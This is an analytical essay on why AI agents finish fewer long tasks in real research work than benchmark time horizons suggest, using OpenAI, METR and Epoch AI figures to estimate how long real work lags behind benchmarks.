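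Better instructions can also supply missing context, but often nobody knows what the agent is missing until it makes a mistake. New employees deal with this by asking questions, which Epoch AI's agents couldn't do. Letting an agent ask a colleague questions might therefore improve its results more than a longer brief would. Review supplies context more slowly, because the agent learns what it needed to know only after doing the work. A reviewer's comments can still help later agents if the harness saves them.

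Missing context can't be the main problem on the Remote Labor Index, because a professional could do each project from the same brief and files. Fable 5.2 still fell short on nearly 60% of the projects. A reader of Hong and colleagues' article cited a breakdown of the Index's early failures, in which 46% were work below a professional standard and 36% were incomplete or malformed. Many of these failures probably came from a lack of skill, especially at operating design and video programs. Better instructions or more context would not have fixed that, though better models evidently have fixed some of it.

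Instructions help least with poor judgment. After GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment, Epoch AI could tell the next agent to set a higher limit on answer length, but the next experiment will probably go wrong in some other way. A more general instruction, such as to check the set-up for faults before interpreting a surprising result, might help, though the agent would still have to recognise which results are surprising.

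A human expert can catch a bad decision of this kind, but only by thinking through the experiment, which is much of the work the employer wanted to hand over. After the expert rejects a bad idea, someone still has to find a better one. METR's researchers could easily say that an AI-designed evaluation wasn't useful, but they still didn't have one that was. The agents in the Kirgis experiment received fifteen rounds of fair criticism from another copy of the model and didn't find a better approach.

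AI reviewers are even less likely to fix poor judgment if they share the worker's faults. In Epoch AI's November tests, models preferred their own output to better work by people. A manager agent with that preference might choose the weaker of two plans and pass it on to every agent it manages.

Such mistakes do more damage in a long project when they are found late. Someone who looks at a cluttered chart can see the problem at once, and the agent can redo the chart the same day. But if an agent picks the wrong question in week three of a research project, the work in every later week can meet its own requirements, and the mistake may not show until the results come in. Reviewing the few decisions that everything else depends on would take much less work than reviewing all fifty weeks, if people could tell in advance which decisions those were.

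Nobody has measured how much of the gap each cause explains, but Epoch AI's tasks would suit an experiment. One group of agents could work as before, a second could see the full rubric from the start, a third could ask a member of staff questions, and a fourth could revise its work after one round of comments. If agents given all three kinds of help still failed, the cause would be a lack of skill or judgment, and longer instructions wouldn't make their work safe to chain.

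## How long are the tasks that AI agents finish in actual use?

People can grade only a small number of agents' tasks by hand. AI companies have far more evidence because they keep records of the work their own researchers give agents all day. In September 2026, OpenAI published success rates drawn from such records, then updated them in November. The new figures suggest that agents working alone finish about half of the tasks that would take a person two or three hours, but are dependable only on tasks of a few minutes.

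### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) covers work that members of its research organisation gave to coding agents between January and July. OpenAI calls all of them researchers, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The records cover most but not all of their use of agents.

To judge whether the agents had succeeded, OpenAI used an "agentic classifier", an AI system that can investigate each case before labelling it. OpenAI grouped the tasks by estimates of how long a person would have taken, whereas METR times people on most of its shorter tasks.

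The success rates include only tasks whose outcome OpenAI could establish, and counting the others could change the rates a lot. For example, if 30% of outcomes were uncertain and agents succeeded at 46% of the rest, the true rate would be 32% if all the uncertain tasks were failures and 62% if they were all successes. Open-ended research is probably excluded more often than code repairs, because it is harder to tell whether it worked.

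A result can also be counted as a success before anyone finds the error in it. On October 6, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

OpenAI's records for the six months before the September post show that people intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded. The November figures count a task as a success only if the agent finished it without intervention.

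### Success by length and by kind of work

The November update used a revised method for both of the months it compared. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these rates of success without intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The kind of work mattered as much as its length. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of tasks in writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users). If success on the two kinds of task were independent, agents would have about a 20% chance of completing a project that needed one of each without help.

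In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) describes the other 75% of those coding tasks as failures. That is too harsh, because the 75% includes any tasks that the agent finished after somebody stepped in, and there could be many of these. If people were still intervening in more than half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, the 35% success rate without help would imply a total success rate of over 70%.

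The two bands of task length are enough for a rough time horizon. Suppose every task in a band sits at the band's midpoint on METR's logarithmic scale, which is 2.8 hours for the shorter band and 5.7 hours for the longer one. METR's curve through those two points gives the following:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

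By this estimate, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months. The 80% horizons are much less certain, because they are far below the shortest tasks in the calculation. The published percentages are whole numbers, and rounding alone could put the 80% horizon anywhere from 12 to 21 minutes in October and from 9 to 17 minutes in March. We therefore can't tell from these figures whether the 80% horizon grew.

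METR's 50% horizon for the strongest models, the task length at which they succeed half the time, is about a working week. That is 18 times as long as the 50% horizon inside OpenAI. Extending OpenAI's October curve to a 40-hour task gives a 13% chance of success without help.

OpenAI nevertheless announced in the September post that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim is compatible with these figures because the definition allows human help and doesn't require a particular success rate, but a chain of tasks that runs without people needs a stricter standard.

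### Researchers choose what to hand over

OpenAI's researchers give agents some kinds of work much more than others. OpenAI sorted what its agents produced using Epoch AI's list of the activities in AI research, which runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. In January, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. By August, technical help and monitoring experiments had grown noticeably, but high-level planning was still a very small share. We can therefore learn little from the success rates about the work that calls for the most judgment.

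Selection can also make agents look worse. Writing a request takes a researcher a few minutes, so it may be worth giving an agent a three-hour task even if the agent has only a one-in-five chance of finishing it. The easier agents are to try, the more often people will give them tasks they are unlikely to finish.

Researchers' choices also change as the models improve, which makes it hard to interpret the rise from 23% to 46%. The table shows two invented histories that both produce it:

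| | March: share of tasks | March: success | October: share of tasks | October: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers hand over more difficult work: tidy tasks | 90% | 25% | 50% | 70% |
| Researchers hand over more difficult work: messy tasks | 10% | 5% | 50% | 22% |
| Researchers learn what agents can do: tidy tasks | 50% | 40% | 90% | 50% |
| Researchers learn what agents can do: messy tasks | 50% | 6% | 10% | 10% |

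Researchers may have begun giving agents harder work, in which case agents improved much more than the average suggests. Researchers may instead have become better at choosing suitable tasks, which would account for most of the improvement.

There is some evidence that the work became more ambitious. OpenAI reports that researchers delegated more high-level and longer tasks as the year went on. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trend among customers using OpenAI's Codex. In about six months, the share of individual users who requested at least one task of more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. That figure counts requests, though, many of which may have failed.

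Both effects probably occurred at OpenAI, but its averages can't separate them. The company could separate them by giving October's agents a sample of the tasks that researchers delegated in March.

The estimates of human time are another source of error. In a study of OpenAI's public Codex code, Epoch AI asked language models to judge how long each change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, on 8% of the days when one of the 41 core contributors was active, that person's changes added up to more than 24 hours of such work, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI calls these estimates imperfect and treats them as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

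A contributor can reach a 24-hour total in one day without any single task being that long, by running several agents on tasks of a few hours each and combining the results. This is a form of chaining in which a person manages the agents.

### Naam's comparison

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argued that forecasts based on METR's horizons are badly wrong. He used the companies' figures to compare the 80% horizons inside OpenAI and Google with the horizons we would expect from benchmark results. Google's figures come from its model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

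Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from Epoch AI's index of benchmark results (ECI). Past models have both an ECI score and a horizon measured by METR, so a newer model's score can be converted into an estimated horizon. Naam also included the horizons from the original *AI 2027* scenario.

| Source of the longer horizon | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's internal horizon |
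|---|---|---|
| Index scores, for matched models | 33 | 41 |
| *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Index scores, for the frontier on September 1, 2026 | 133 | 177 |

The frontier horizon in the last row is 26.7 hours. Dividing it by 133 gives an internal 80% horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI, and dividing it by 177 gives about nine minutes at Google. OpenAI's two published bands gave 16 minutes, which is close enough to 12 given the rounding.

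The matched and frontier ratios differ because they use different models' benchmark results. The matched ratios compare the benchmark horizon of a company's models with their internal horizon, which is based on how they did when the company's staff used them. The frontier ratios replace that benchmark horizon with the one for the strongest models from any company on September 1. If the internal horizons are the same in both comparisons, the matched models have benchmark horizons of 6.6 hours at OpenAI and 6.2 hours at Google, about a quarter of the frontier's 26.7 hours.

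So the ratios of 33 and 41 are better measures of how much harder real work is than benchmark work, because the larger ratios also include the frontier's lead over the models people were using. The larger ratios are still useful for showing how far the agents in someone's own office may fall short of a record horizon.

The frontier figure, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, also looks high next to METR's measurements. A model with an 80% horizon that long would normally have a 50% horizon of 107 to 160 hours, or roughly three to four working weeks. A model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours usually has an 80% horizon of about seven to ten hours, which is 35 to 50 times OpenAI's 12 minutes and near Naam's matched ratio.

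Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and found that people remained involved even as some parts of the work were becoming automated. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. This figure can't be converted into a time horizon because code changes vary so much in length.

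### Could something else explain the gap?

Naam reports that critics object that the index may not be the right measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, and that some real tasks are impossible. These horizons may also be hard to compare, because the human times may not mean the same thing in each.

The objection to the index has some merit, because a small error in a model's score becomes a large error in its estimated horizon. If two points on the index correspond to one doubling, a score that is four points too high makes the horizon four times too long. This may partly explain the 26.7 hours. The gap remains, however, since METR's own measurements give nearly the same ratio as Naam's matched models.

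Anthropic's position is harder to judge because it hasn't published success rates in as much detail as OpenAI, so Naam uses little or none of its data. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic has instead published the share of its AI research and development work that Claude led, which rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises, and Claude itself made some of the ratings. Because this figure is a share of all work, it isn't comparable with a success rate on delegated tasks.

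Anthropic's models could close the gap between benchmark and real-work horizons only if their lead over OpenAI's were much larger in real work than on benchmarks. If their horizons were four times as long as OpenAI's in both, the gap would still be a factor of 33. Epoch AI's November tests are some evidence of such a difference, since Claude Fable 5.2 did much better than GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch AI's own work, although the two score about the same on the index.

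Impossible tasks could account for part of the gap. METR's original tasks were all possible, but a researcher may ask an agent to fix an experiment that nobody could get to work. If 15% of delegated tasks of every length were impossible, agents would have completed 54% of the possible two-to-four-hour tasks in October and 41% of the possible four-to-eight-hour ones. The same calculation as before would then give an 80% horizon of 33 minutes instead of 16, which would halve the gap.

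Impossible tasks could explain all of the failures only if they made up more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks, which seems unlikely for work that researchers chose to hand over. Companies could check by giving people a sample of the same tasks. If the researchers themselves completed only 70%, a 46% success rate would look much better.

The objection does show that 80% is an awkward success rate for the comparison. Real tasks fail for many reasons unrelated to length, such as an unclear request, a broken server or a researcher who changes the plan. If those caused a fifth of tasks to fail, even the shortest would succeed only 80% of the time, and there would be no 80% horizon to measure. At 50% success the gap is 18, and these failures affect it less.

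Differences in how METR and OpenAI measure human time could explain even more of the gap. METR times newcomers, whereas OpenAI estimates how long "a human" would take, without specifying how familiar that person is with the work. If OpenAI's classifier bases its estimates on one of the company's own researchers, a newcomer could take much longer than its 12 minutes. In METR's test on its own code, newcomers took about 80 minutes longer than the maintainers, even on five-minute repairs. Adding 80 minutes to OpenAI's 12 would shrink the matched gap from a factor of 33 to about four. At 50% success, the same correction would reduce it from a factor of 18 to about 11.

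That correction relies on four small repairs, and it would be wrong if the classifier's estimates already assume a newcomer. But it is too large for 33 to be treated as a measured constant. Most of these corrections make the gap smaller. The main bias in the other direction is that researchers keep the work they don't trust agents to do, so the gap is probably larger for all AI research than for delegated tasks.

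### Turning a gap into a delay

As long as the gap stays constant, real work lags behind benchmarks by

delay = doubling time × log₂(gap)

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the gaps above become these delays:

| Comparison | Gap | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 80% success, matched models at OpenAI, with 80 minutes added for newcomers | 4 | 8 months |
| 50% success, METR's working week against OpenAI's two bands | 18 | 15 months |
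| 80% success, matched models at OpenAI | 33 | 18 months |
| 80% success, matched models at Google | 41 | 19 months |
| 80% success, frontier against OpenAI | 133 | 25 months |
| 80% success, frontier against Google | 177 | 27 months |

The delay is the time between when an AI system first reaches a week-long horizon on benchmarks and when one first does so in real work, at the same success rate. Large differences in the gap change the delay only modestly. A gap of 133 is four times as large as a gap of 33 but adds only two doublings, or about seven months.

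Agents reached 50% success on week-long benchmark tasks in late 2026, so they would be able to do half of real week-long tasks by early 2028. They haven't yet reached 80% on the benchmark tasks. Models with an 80% horizon of seven to ten hours need another seven to nine months to reach 40 hours on benchmarks. With a 33-fold gap between benchmark and real task lengths, they would reach 80% on real week-long tasks another 18 months later, around the end of 2028 or the start of 2029. By then, the 50% horizon on benchmarks would be about three working years.

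These delays would be serious for someone who hoped to chain week-long tasks now, but chaining would keep its advantage because the gap delays single agents too. Starting from OpenAI's 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes, an agent would need about 15 months to reach real week-long tasks and 35 months to reach real year-long ones. If the week-long tasks can be chained, year-long projects become possible 20 months sooner than without chaining, the same head start as benchmark horizons give.

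Until then, a company can split a long project into shorter tasks. A working year contains about 900 tasks of 2 hours 13 minutes, each with a 50% chance of success, or 10,000 tasks of 12 minutes, each with an 80% chance. If a person spends three minutes specifying and checking each 12-minute task, the total is 500 hours, a quarter of a working year. That would still be a large saving, provided that the work can be divided into such short tasks and three minutes is enough to catch the mistakes.

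OpenAI's researchers already seem to work somewhat like this. The Rundown AI reports that in October, more than two thirds of them had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once, and that agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour workdays in total per researcher per day. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to have frontier agents for three months. People can value agents this highly even though the agents are dependable only on short tasks, because people supply the plan, the checks and the next request. Some of the people OpenAI interviewed complained about "AI slop" and about the agents' research judgment.

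### If the gap is growing

The formula fails if real-world horizons grow more slowly than benchmark ones. Naam argues that they do, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. The two published bands also suggest slower growth at 50% success, with a doubling time of about five months instead of 3.6.

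The delay then depends on the length of the task. If the 80% horizon on benchmarks is 6.6 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, agents would reach week-long benchmark tasks in about nine months. If the horizon in real work is 12 minutes and doubles every five months, they would reach week-long real tasks in about 38 months, which is 29 months later. For year-long tasks the delay would be 37 months, because each doubling of task length adds 1.4 months.

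There is stronger evidence that a gap exists than that it is growing. Four months is barely enough time for one doubling, and a change in what researchers delegate could slow the measured growth even if agents kept improving at the same rate. If OpenAI's researchers gave agents messier work in October than in June, the success rate within each band of task length would have risen by less than if the tasks had stayed the same.

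### How forecasters treat the gap

Naam opens by citing *AI 2027* for the prediction that by 2027 AI systems should be able to do tasks that take people years. The passage begins "If the trend continues to speed up", so the prediction depends on METR's trend continuing to accelerate. Many readers apply that trend to everyday research work. Comparing the prediction with such work tests whether they should do so more than it tests the trend itself.

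The AI Futures Project allowed for a gap in the timeline forecast it published with *AI 2027*. One of its models, "benchmarks and gaps", predicted when AI systems would reach the top of a research engineering benchmark, then added time for ways real work is harder, such as larger codebases and less feedback. The other model extended METR's trend to the horizon an AI would need to automate coding. A forecaster can allow for the gap in that model by requiring a longer horizon. For example, if automating coding takes a real horizon of 40 hours and benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as real ones, the required benchmark horizon is 1,320 hours, or 33 working weeks.

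Both methods work well if the gap stays constant. If it widens, a forecaster who sets the requirement using today's gap will predict automation too early, and the error will be larger for more distant dates.

Researchers can also measure progress in AI research directly, as METR tried to do at Anthropic in a report published on November 5. According to The Rundown AI, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. METR had no controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

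If AI speeds up its own development, a given gap takes less time to cross. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which take 18 months at the current pace and nine months if the pace doubles. But progress on real work would have to speed up too. Anthropic's models could improve at clearly defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before without improving any faster at research with unclear goals, and then the gap would widen.
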